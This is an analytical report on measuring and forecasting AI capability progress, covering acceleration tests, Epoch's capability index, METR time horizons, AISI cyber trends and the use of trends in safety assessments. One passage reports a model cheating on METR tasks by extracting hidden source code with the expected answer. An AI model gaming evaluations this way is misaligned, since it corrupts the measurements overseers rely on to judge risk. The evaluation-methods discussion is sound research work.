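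Two separate lines, which don't have to meet, fit these scores perfectly. Both have a slope of 4, and the second is 8 points above where the first would have continued. Fitting both lines that must meet and lines that don't have to is therefore sensible whenever the scores might contain a jump. But the separate lines have one more number to adjust, so with noisy scores they can show a jump where there was none.

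### A simulation with a known answer

Real data can't show how well such a test works, because nobody knows for certain whether the pace changed. Ho and colleagues therefore simulated models and benchmarks for which they knew the answer. In their example, 600 models are released at random times over ten years. Capability rises at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and at twice that rate afterwards, with random variation between models of 0.05 units. On the same scale, the best real models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year.

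The example also has 30 benchmarks, which keep getting harder at the old pace. Each model takes a randomly chosen quarter of them, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The test estimates every model's capability from only the remaining scores, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It then fits two lines to the estimates for the best models at each time, and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes is above a set limit.

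At a moderate noise level, the test detected a doubling of the pace within 2 to 3 months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

The test was much worse at avoiding false alarms. In simulated histories with a constant pace, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the monitoring period. Ho and colleagues conclude that an alarm is a reason to investigate further and needs support from other evidence. They describe their detection rule as fairly ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing might do better. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, is one such method.

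Another team would need the published code to repeat the simulation, because the paper gives inconsistent settings. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times and cases in which 25% of models speed up, but the appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and cases in which 10% do. The appendix also says that its example uses the observed rate of about 0.55 units a year, but the example gains 3.5 units over ten years, or 0.35 a year.

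Two other problems make the results harder to judge. The appendix's formula adds random variation only to models released before the acceleration. This is probably a slip, but if the simulation worked that way, accelerations would have been too easy to detect. The main text also refers readers to the appendix for details of the false alarms, but the appendix doesn't include them.

### How long a faster pace takes to show

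A simple calculation shows why noise matters so much. Suppose that an analyst knows the old trend exactly and also knows the date on which it changed. After *t* years, the average model is *d* × *t* above the old line, where *d* is the change in slope. If individual models vary around the trend by σ, the standard error of the estimated slope change is

σ ÷ √(sum of *t*² over all models since the change).

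If λ models come out each year, evenly spaced, the sum after *T* years is about λ*T*³/3. Suppose that the analyst reports a change when the estimate reaches *z* standard errors. A typical estimate reaches that level when

*d* = *z*σ√(3/(λ*T*³)).

Solving for *T* gives the delay:

*T* = (3*z*²σ²/(λ*d*²))^(1/3).

The cube root means that extra models help surprisingly little:

| Change | Effect on the delay |
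|---|---|
| Three times as many models | 31% shorter |
| Eight times as many models | 50% shorter |
| Half the noise | 37% shorter |
| Eight times the noise | 4 times as long |

Models released soon after the change contribute little to the estimate, because they are still close to the old line. Waiting longer helps more than adding models, because later models are further from the old line. Reducing the noise also helps, for example by running more benchmarks on each model.

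With *z* = 2, σ = 0.05 and *d* = 0.55, which is a doubling of the usual pace, the delay is 1.4 months for 60 models a year and 2.8 months for 8 a year. The second figure is rough because only about two models would come out in that time. At these delays, the test would miss the change about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the delays would be 1.8 and 3.5 months.

The case with 8 models a year is close to the present. Since September 2024, the ECI has had about seven new records a year, which vary by around 1.2 points from a trend that rises 14 points a year. Relative to the pace, this noise is almost the same as in the example. If the pace doubled today, detecting the change from public records would therefore take about three months, and probably longer, because nobody would know the date of the change in advance.

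With 60 models a year, the simulation took 2 to 3 months to detect the change, while the formula gives 1.4 months. The longer delay is unsurprising because the simulated test also had to estimate the old trend and the breakpoint, and it used only the best models. The two agree closely on the effect of noise. When noise increases eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, the formula predicts a delay four times as long, and the simulation found one 4.1 times as long.

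The formula and the simulation give different results for stronger accelerations. When the pace becomes four times as fast, the slope changes by three times as much as when the pace doubles, so the formula predicts a delay 52% shorter than for a doubling. When the pace becomes eight times as fast, the predicted delay is 73% shorter than for a doubling. In the simulation, the delays differed only slightly, which Ho and colleagues call surprising and don't explain.

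False alarms may account for part of this. A test that often reports an acceleration when there is none will also report many real ones by chance, before they have had much effect on the scores. Weak accelerations would then appear quicker to detect than they are.

The rate of model releases also limits how quickly any test can detect a change. For an eightfold acceleration, the formula gives a delay of 12 days. At 60 models a year, only two would appear in that time, which is too few to estimate both a new slope and the date it began.

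A very strong acceleration can also make the benchmarks less useful. The simulated benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace, so rapidly improving models would eventually get nearly everything right, and the simulation discarded scores above 95%. This may partly explain why an eightfold acceleration was no easier to detect than a fourfold one. All these effects could also influence the results for noise, so the close agreement there may be partly luck.

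### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose the pace increases in 10% of the periods an analyst examines, and the test detects 90% of those increases. In 1,000 periods, there would be 100 accelerations, and the test would detect 90 of them. With a false alarm rate of 38%, the other 900 periods would produce 342 false alarms. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be correct.

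If the detection rate stays at 90%, other false alarm rates give these results:

| False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 54% | 16% |
| 38% | 21% |
| 14% | 42% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 91% |

An alarm at the average rate therefore raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to under 2%. A noisy test like this is better for ruling out an acceleration than for establishing one.

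A second measure helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If two such tests with these error rates both raised an alarm, the chance of a real acceleration would be 38%. The gain would usually be smaller, because most measures of AI progress use many of the same models, and an unusually good model would raise the slope on both.

An analyst can also set the limit by simulating, say, 1,000 series with the real release dates, realistic noise and no change of pace, and fitting two lines to each. If 50 of the series have a slope ratio above 2.6, a limit of 2.6 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. But a test with that limit would usually miss a true doubling of the pace. It may be better to start an investigation at a lower limit and wait for several more models before announcing a new trend.

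### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues also applied their test to real models released since 2023. The test put the breakpoint in April 2024, although the chart's caption gives March. The pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just below the twofold increase they required for an alarm. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, the pace rose by a factor of about 1.7 and the breakpoint was in mid-2024.

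The difference between 1.95 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, as a later analysis shows, so 1.95 should not be treated as evidence against an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined lines to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 possible breakpoints. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, or 1.85 times.

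Two lines fitted better than one, even after penalties for the extra parameters. The AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. To see how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records. Two lines scored better in 90% of the resamples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate of progress to the earlier one ran from 1.3 to 3.1, so an acceleration seems likely but its size is very uncertain.

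The 90% interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The first reasoning models came out after it ended, on 12 September 2024, but they may still be the reason progress sped up. They brought a jump, and joined lines can date a change too early when the data contain a jump, as they did in the invented series.

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed by comparing eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, joined lines, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that steepen smoothly. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is more demanding than checking how closely a curve fits past data, because a curve fitted to noise usually predicts badly.

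The separate lines predicted best overall on the three measures that showed an acceleration. Some of the smooth curves also did well on individual measures, so the researchers couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up at a particular moment.

The three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. Progress may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to check. On WeirdML, the measure that showed no acceleration, models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

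Epoch AI updated its estimates with data up to 1 September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. On 12 September 2024, the fitted line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is nearly nine months of progress at the slower pace.

The two lines overlap in time, because the slower one, for models without reasoning, continues until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Developers may have been putting less effort into these models by then, which would have reduced the line's slope. The researchers also sorted the earlier models by hand and counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

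These records show no sign of another acceleration. On the recalculated scores, the record rose from 136.6 to 150.0 between o1-mini and GPT-5, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year. The two rates are almost identical, though both are rough because each is based on only two models.

The update also gives a 90% range for the next record. For 3 September 2026, the range was 162.0 to 170.8, with the trend at 165.3. A new record would have had to be more than 5.5 points above the trend, or nearly five months ahead of it, to exceed the range.

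According to Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. This account is second-hand, and METR reportedly warned that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### A revised pace for cyberattacks

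The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, revised its estimate of the pace of progress within three months. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

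If a model today can just manage a task that takes an expert an hour, an 8-month doubling time puts the horizon at 2.8 hours after a year, and a 4.7-month doubling time puts it at 5.9 hours. The number of doublings a year rises from 1.5 to about 2.6, so the revised pace is 1.7 times the earlier one.

An estimate of the pace of progress can change when testers add a few models or start the trend at a later date, so progress didn't necessarily speed up between November and February. The estimate also depends on the test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the February figure was for an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Anyone comparing the pace in two periods should use the same tasks, success rate and token limit for both.

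Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. Later models could settle the question. Suppose a model's time horizon is twice what the 4.7-month trend predicts. If this was a single jump and the doubling time is still 4.7 months, a model released 4.7 months later should still be at about twice the trend. If the doubling time has halved instead, that model should be at four times the trend.

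A study of AI's offensive cyber capabilities also found a faster pace in recent years. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's time-horizon method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The doubling times of 9.8 and 5.7 months differ by a factor of 1.7, but this understates the change because the longer period includes the faster recent years. If the series runs from early 2019 to early 2026 and both figures describe average growth, the doubling time before 2024 was about 14 months. The pace would then have increased by a factor of about 2.5. Analysts can avoid this mistake by comparing periods that don't overlap.

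### Do capability scores have a meaningful unit?

All these ratios assume that a gain of one point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Critics object that capability scores have no such unit. A higher score usually means a better model, but going from 120 to 130 may not take as much progress as going from 150 to 160, or may take more. If the steps do differ, an apparent acceleration may come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

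Whether progress in time horizons appears to accelerate can depend on the scale. If the horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years, the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, so progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. AISI and Lyptus both chose doublings, which is reasonable, but neither scale is the only correct one.

The ECI's unit comes from the S-shaped curve it assumes for every benchmark. On any single benchmark, that curve makes the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% equal gains in capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that scale, the last step is less than a third as large as the first. Both versions predicted scores about equally well, so the data did not show which scale was right. Ho and colleagues don't report whether the 2024 breakpoint also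 appears on the second scale.

Smoothly rescaling a score can't create or remove a sharp break in its slope, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. If the slope suddenly rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the ratio between the two stays at 1.9. But analysts usually have to average over years, and the ratio of average slopes depends on the scale. Suppose a score rises from 111 to 127 in the two years before the break and to 157 in the two years after it. The ratio of the average slopes is 1.9 on the original scale, 2.2 using squared scores and 1.6 using the logarithms of the scores.

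Neither of these rescalings removes the acceleration. To remove it, a scale would have to count each point above 127 as roughly half of a point below it. Benchmarks might produce such a distortion. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. If those tests separate recent models more sharply than the index assumes, steady progress could appear to speed up when the tests came into use.

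Ho and colleagues recalculated the index 100 times with randomly chosen sets of benchmarks and got a median pace of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55. This shows that the overall pace didn't depend on a few benchmarks, but it doesn't test the ratio between the paces before and after 2024.

Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies had reported results than on benchmarks for which they hadn't, a difference equal to between two and three months of progress. A difference that size could easily be due to chance, so it was not good evidence that companies had tuned their models to the benchmarks they reported.

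Agreement between different measures is a stronger reply. The ECI and METR's time horizons use different tasks and scales, yet both suggest that progress sped up in 2024. However, *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's first sign of this came from only six data points. Both measures could also be distorted in the same way if they rely more on long reasoning tasks for recent models than for older ones. The constant pace of progress on WeirdML could mean either that the other measures are distorted or that the acceleration was limited to certain skills.

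In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show a straight line than the logarithm of time horizon is, because the ECI uses more data and more varied data. This variety protects the index from the peculiarities of a single benchmark, but the index still lacks a natural unit because adding benchmarks doesn't change the assumption about the S-shaped curve.

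A more direct check would be to run all the models on benchmarks that existed before the suspected break and are hard enough to measure the later models. If the pace still increased, new benchmarks couldn't be the cause. The analyst could then repeat the comparison on several plausible scales and report the range of ratios between the later and earlier pace. For a practical decision, a quantity with its own unit may be better, such as the cost of completing a particular kind of cyberattack.

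## Forecasting from few and uneven measurements

People who plan for AI usually need to know about models that don't exist yet. The simplest forecast extends a trend line beyond the last model. Its accuracy depends on how many models the line is fitted to, when they came out, how reliable their scores are and how far ahead the forecast reaches. It also depends on whether progress keeps following the same trend, which no formula can guarantee.

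### The error in extending a straight line

Suppose the scores of *n* models scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of σ. If an analyst extends the line to a date *t*₀, its standard error there is

σ√(1/*n* + (*t*₀ − *m*)²/*S*),

where *m* is the average release date and *S* is the sum of the squared gaps between each release date and *m*. The error grows with distance from the middle of the data, because a small mistake in the slope matters more further out.

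The next model will also land somewhat above or below the line, as earlier ones did. The standard error in predicting its score is therefore larger:

σ√(1 + 1/*n* + (*t*₀ − *m*)²/*S*).

If the models are evenly spaced over two years, the two formulas give:

| Forecast beyond the last model | Line, 8 models | Line, 24 models | Next score, 8 models | Next score, 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.88σ | 0.55σ | 1.33σ | 1.14σ |
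| One year | 1.14σ | 0.71σ | 1.51σ | 1.23σ |
| Two years | 1.66σ | 1.04σ | 1.94σ | 1.44σ |

For the one-year forecast, tripling the number of models cuts the line's error by 38% but the total error by only 19%. Even with an unlimited number of models, the total error would still be 1σ.

With few models, the analyst also has to estimate σ from little data, which widens the forecast range further. A 95% range for the one-year forecast extends 3.7σ to either side with 8 models and 2.5σ with 24. If σ is 1.2 points, roughly the scatter of recent records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, those margins are 4.4 and 3.0 points, or about 3.8 and 2.6 months of progress at 14 points a year.

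Uneven spacing can make a forecast depend on a single model. Suppose one model came out at the start of the two years and the other seven in the last six months. The formula puts the line's error a year ahead at only 0.94σ, lower than with even spacing. But the old model largely determines the slope, so if its score is 3 points too low, the forecast is 2 points too high. Without the old model, the error would be 2.9σ.

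### What the formula leaves out

The newest model strongly affects the forecast because it sits at the end of the trend line. In the eight-model example, a newest score that is 3 points too high raises the one-year forecast by 2.1 points. With 24 models, the same error raises the forecast by 0.8 points. Analysts tend to refit their trends just after a surprising result, when luck is most likely to have played a part. In November 2026, many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on one chart. A simple precaution is to publish forecasts fitted with and without the newest model.

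Fitting only the record-setting models adds another error, because a model is more likely to set a record when its score is too high by chance. If three companies release equally capable models at the same time, and chance moves each score by about 1.2 points, the best score will be about 1 point too high on average. This has little effect on the slope if the number of competitors stays the same, but a lucky record can also keep better models out of the series. If a model whose true score is 150 gets 153, a successor that correctly scores 152 is left out, and progress appears to stop until another model beats 153. Using the best model from each leading company avoids some of this and gives the analyst more data points.

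The formula also assumes that errors in different models' scores are independent. But the models are scored on the same tests, so a faulty question or a wrong answer key affects all of them, and adding models won't average the error out. An error that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change the slope, but one that mainly affects the hardest questions distorts it, because only the newest models can answer those questions.

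### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known forecasts of this kind extend METR's time horizons, a measure METR introduced in March 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025). METR measures how long a task is by paying skilled people to do it and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

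A model attempts each task several times, and METR then fits the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, the 80% horizon is 80 minutes if β is 1, but only 20 minutes if β is 0.5.

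The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. In a January note on such misreadings (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors also said that many people overstated the precision of the results. A model with a given horizon does not succeed half the time at every task of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

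### One year ahead from Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, had the longest horizon in the table at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR also gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. To project the horizon, one multiplies it by 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year:

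| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after a year | Range from the interval for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |

The choice of trend changes the forecast by a factor of almost five. The ranges in the last column are too narrow because they ignore uncertainty about the doubling times. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 26 to 57 hours even if the 320 minutes is exactly right. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

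The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The shorter doubling time came mostly from the change of tasks, but it could be mistaken for an acceleration.

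METR corrected the estimates on 3 March. As METR (2026) explained later that month, its software had included a penalty on large values of β, which made the fitted curves too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, the one-year projections would fall to 74, 30 and 15 hours, even before the trends were refitted.

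### Where the measurement runs out

A good estimate of the horizon needs tasks on both sides of it, some that the model can do and some that it can't. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of those under timed conditions. None was longer than 30 hours. When METR put Claude Mythos Preview on its chart in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

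The problem was already visible in February, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from roughly 5 to 66 hours. At an 89-day doubling time, that interval covers nearly eleven months of progress. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

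METR's checks show how much the result depended on a few tasks. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from public machine-learning tasks, several of which Opus 4.6 completed every time although Opus 4.5 had mostly failed them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was generally strong at that kind of work.

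Failures on very easy tasks can also lengthen the measured horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. The fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to account for those failures, so it dropped to 50% success at a shorter task length.

An error in the human times affects every model. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were uniformly too slow, all the horizons would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would still be right. But METR found that it was particularly likely to have overestimated the times for the longest tasks. One rough correction for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere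 from zero to 60%. If only the latest models' horizons fell by 30%, a 16-fold rise in a year would become an 11-fold rise, and the doubling time would go from 91 days to 105.

Cheating can affect horizon estimates even more than task lengths do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. Depending on how METR scored such attempts, the estimated horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. At an 89-day doubling time, that gap represents more than 13 months of progress.

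Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee points out, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Timing three people on each of ten such tasks would cost at least $240,000.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs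 useful. A trend fitted to programming tasks may therefore not hold for research that depends on such judgement.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

A constant doubling time means exponential growth. Doubling times will shorten if progress is speeding up, and the horizon will level off if progress runs into a limit. Ho and colleagues note that slower growth in training compute could slow progress, while AI's contribution to research could speed it up.

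METR prefers the exponential curve, which in its 2025 paper fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date. METR rejects a levelling-off curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Before growth slows, such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the final level.

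A constant doubling time fits more recent data less well. METR's three doubling times get shorter as the starting date gets later, which could result from either faster-than-exponential growth or a single increase in the growth rate around 2024.

Three invented curves show why early data can't settle this. All start at a horizon of one hour. One levels off at 100 hours, one doubles every four months, and in one the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

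| Month | Levels off | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2.9 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 12 | 7.9 hours | 8.0 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 18 | 20 hours | 23 hours | 29 hours |
| 24 | 42 hours | 64 hours | 150 hours |

During the first year the curves differ by at most about 12%, and current estimates are far less precise than that. The curves separate quickly in the second year, but by then the horizons are beyond what METR's 2026 tasks could measure reliably. The fastest curve becomes infinite at month 45, which only means that the formula stops being useful before then.

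Better measurements would help more than extra models. Suppose horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling and eight models come out at even intervals over the two years. The bend in the fastest curve is then only about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to distinguish the curve reliably from a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Tripling the number of models raises this ratio to 2.1, and halving the scatter with the original eight raises it to 2.8.

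To reduce the scatter at the top of the range, METR would need many tasks lasting from perhaps 20 to 300 hours, with measured human times. It would also have to run the older models on the same tasks, so that a change of test couldn't be mistaken for a change in the trend. The 80% horizon is an easier check because it stays within range for longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 64 hours and a β of 0.7 has an 80% horizon of about 9 hours. But 80% horizons are even more sensitive to the choice of curve. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double them.

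### Steps, slopes and real research tasks

METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, which raised a similar dispute about whether the company's progress had jumped or sped up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and attributed most of the change to help from AI, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

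Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step at Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the public models' scores, but not the scores once METR included internal models. dprkay (2026) replotted the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well. METR's interval for the change of pace ran from about 1.3 to 3 times. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the next year's gain could be anywhere from about 20 to 45 points, so forecasters still face a wide range even after finding that progress has sped up.

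A different objection is that benchmark horizons are weak evidence of how models perform on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons greatly exceed what models can do on research tasks at OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is widening. He points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

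*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

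This calculation uses just two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that both sides may be partly right. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks seems to have grown almost as fast as METR's, from a much lower level, while the length of task the agents can do reliably has barely changed. A forecast of when companies can leave research to AI should therefore state the success rate it assumes and use tasks like the ones the AI would do.

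### Forecasts and what happened

Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They had deliberately picked the worst moment, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that set a record on their scale from October onwards was a reasoning model. The small miss is encouraging, but this is one forecast over one year. They also extended the trend by three years from late 2025. Their interval for the pace, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives gains of 1.35 to 2.0 units. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizons, the higher gain implies a horizon about 11 times as long as the lower gain does.

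One can run a similar check on METR's first trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. Opus 4.5 arrived nine months later, and METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes. A seven-month doubling time would have given 136 minutes, and a four-month doubling time, the faster pace that METR thought might have begun in 2024, would have given 265. The measurement was much closer to the faster trend, but its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it didn't rule out the slower one.

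In mid-January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case progress had sped up. After METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

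The strength of that conclusion depends on the noise in one measurement. An estimate of 12 hours in early February grows to 38 hours by the end of December even with a 196-day doubling time, which is close to the top of her range. The 7 hours that METR got with private tasks alone grows to 23 hours at the same pace, almost exactly her original forecast. The result for Opus 4.6 was a good reason to raise the top of her range, but it didn't show on its own that the forecast had failed.

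Forecasts of accelerating growth have also missed. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for 80% horizons. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that this curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. This is strong evidence against that curve, but a faster-than-exponential curve that bends later or more gently could still fit.

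### Using a trend to argue that the next models are safe

An evaluator can use a trend to assess the risk from models that don't exist yet. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed the risk from that model and from those OpenAI might develop over the following six months. METR reasoned that a dangerous model would need a much longer time horizon than the current one, and that no model would reach it before the next assessment if horizons kept growing at the usual pace.

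Suppose that a horizon below 40 hours is safe (an invented threshold). Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, six months of progress at an 89-day doubling time gives 22 hours, which seems well under the threshold. But starting from the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 gives 51 hours, so a plausible error in the starting estimate is enough to put the forecast over the threshold.

The gap between the projected horizon and the threshold works like the safety buffer in a company's policy, and the argument fails if a jump is larger than the gap. Going from the projected 22 hours to the 40-hour threshold takes 0.85 of a doubling, or about two and a half months of progress at this pace. A jump of seven months, the size of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, would take the horizon to about 117 hours, nearly three times the threshold. With a 196-day doubling time, the projection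 is only 10 hours, and reaching 40 would take a jump of nearly 13 months.

A lasting increase in pace can have the same effect without any jump. If the doubling time halves from 89 days to about 44 just after the assessment, six months of progress leads to 93 hours instead of 22. Shortening the assessment's period of validity protects against this better than fitting the trend more carefully. After two months at the faster pace, the figure is only about 14 hours, and the evaluator can then measure again.

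The evaluator also has to start from the most capable model available. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days later, had a horizon of 289 minutes. An argument about OpenAI's models alone can reasonably start from 173 minutes, but an argument about the whole industry that started there would have been out of date within a week. Internal models cause the same problem, because a company may already be using one that is months ahead of the public trend.

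Once models approach the limit of the test, the argument stops working even if progress is smooth. The interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, so the data couldn't show that the model was below a 40-hour threshold on the day METR measured it. An evaluator in this position needs harder tests or a different kind of evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 partly by running it on five difficult tasks, with ten working days of access. METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Such an assessment can find warning signs that a time horizon would miss, but one model's results on five tasks don't provide a trend for forecasting the next model's capability.
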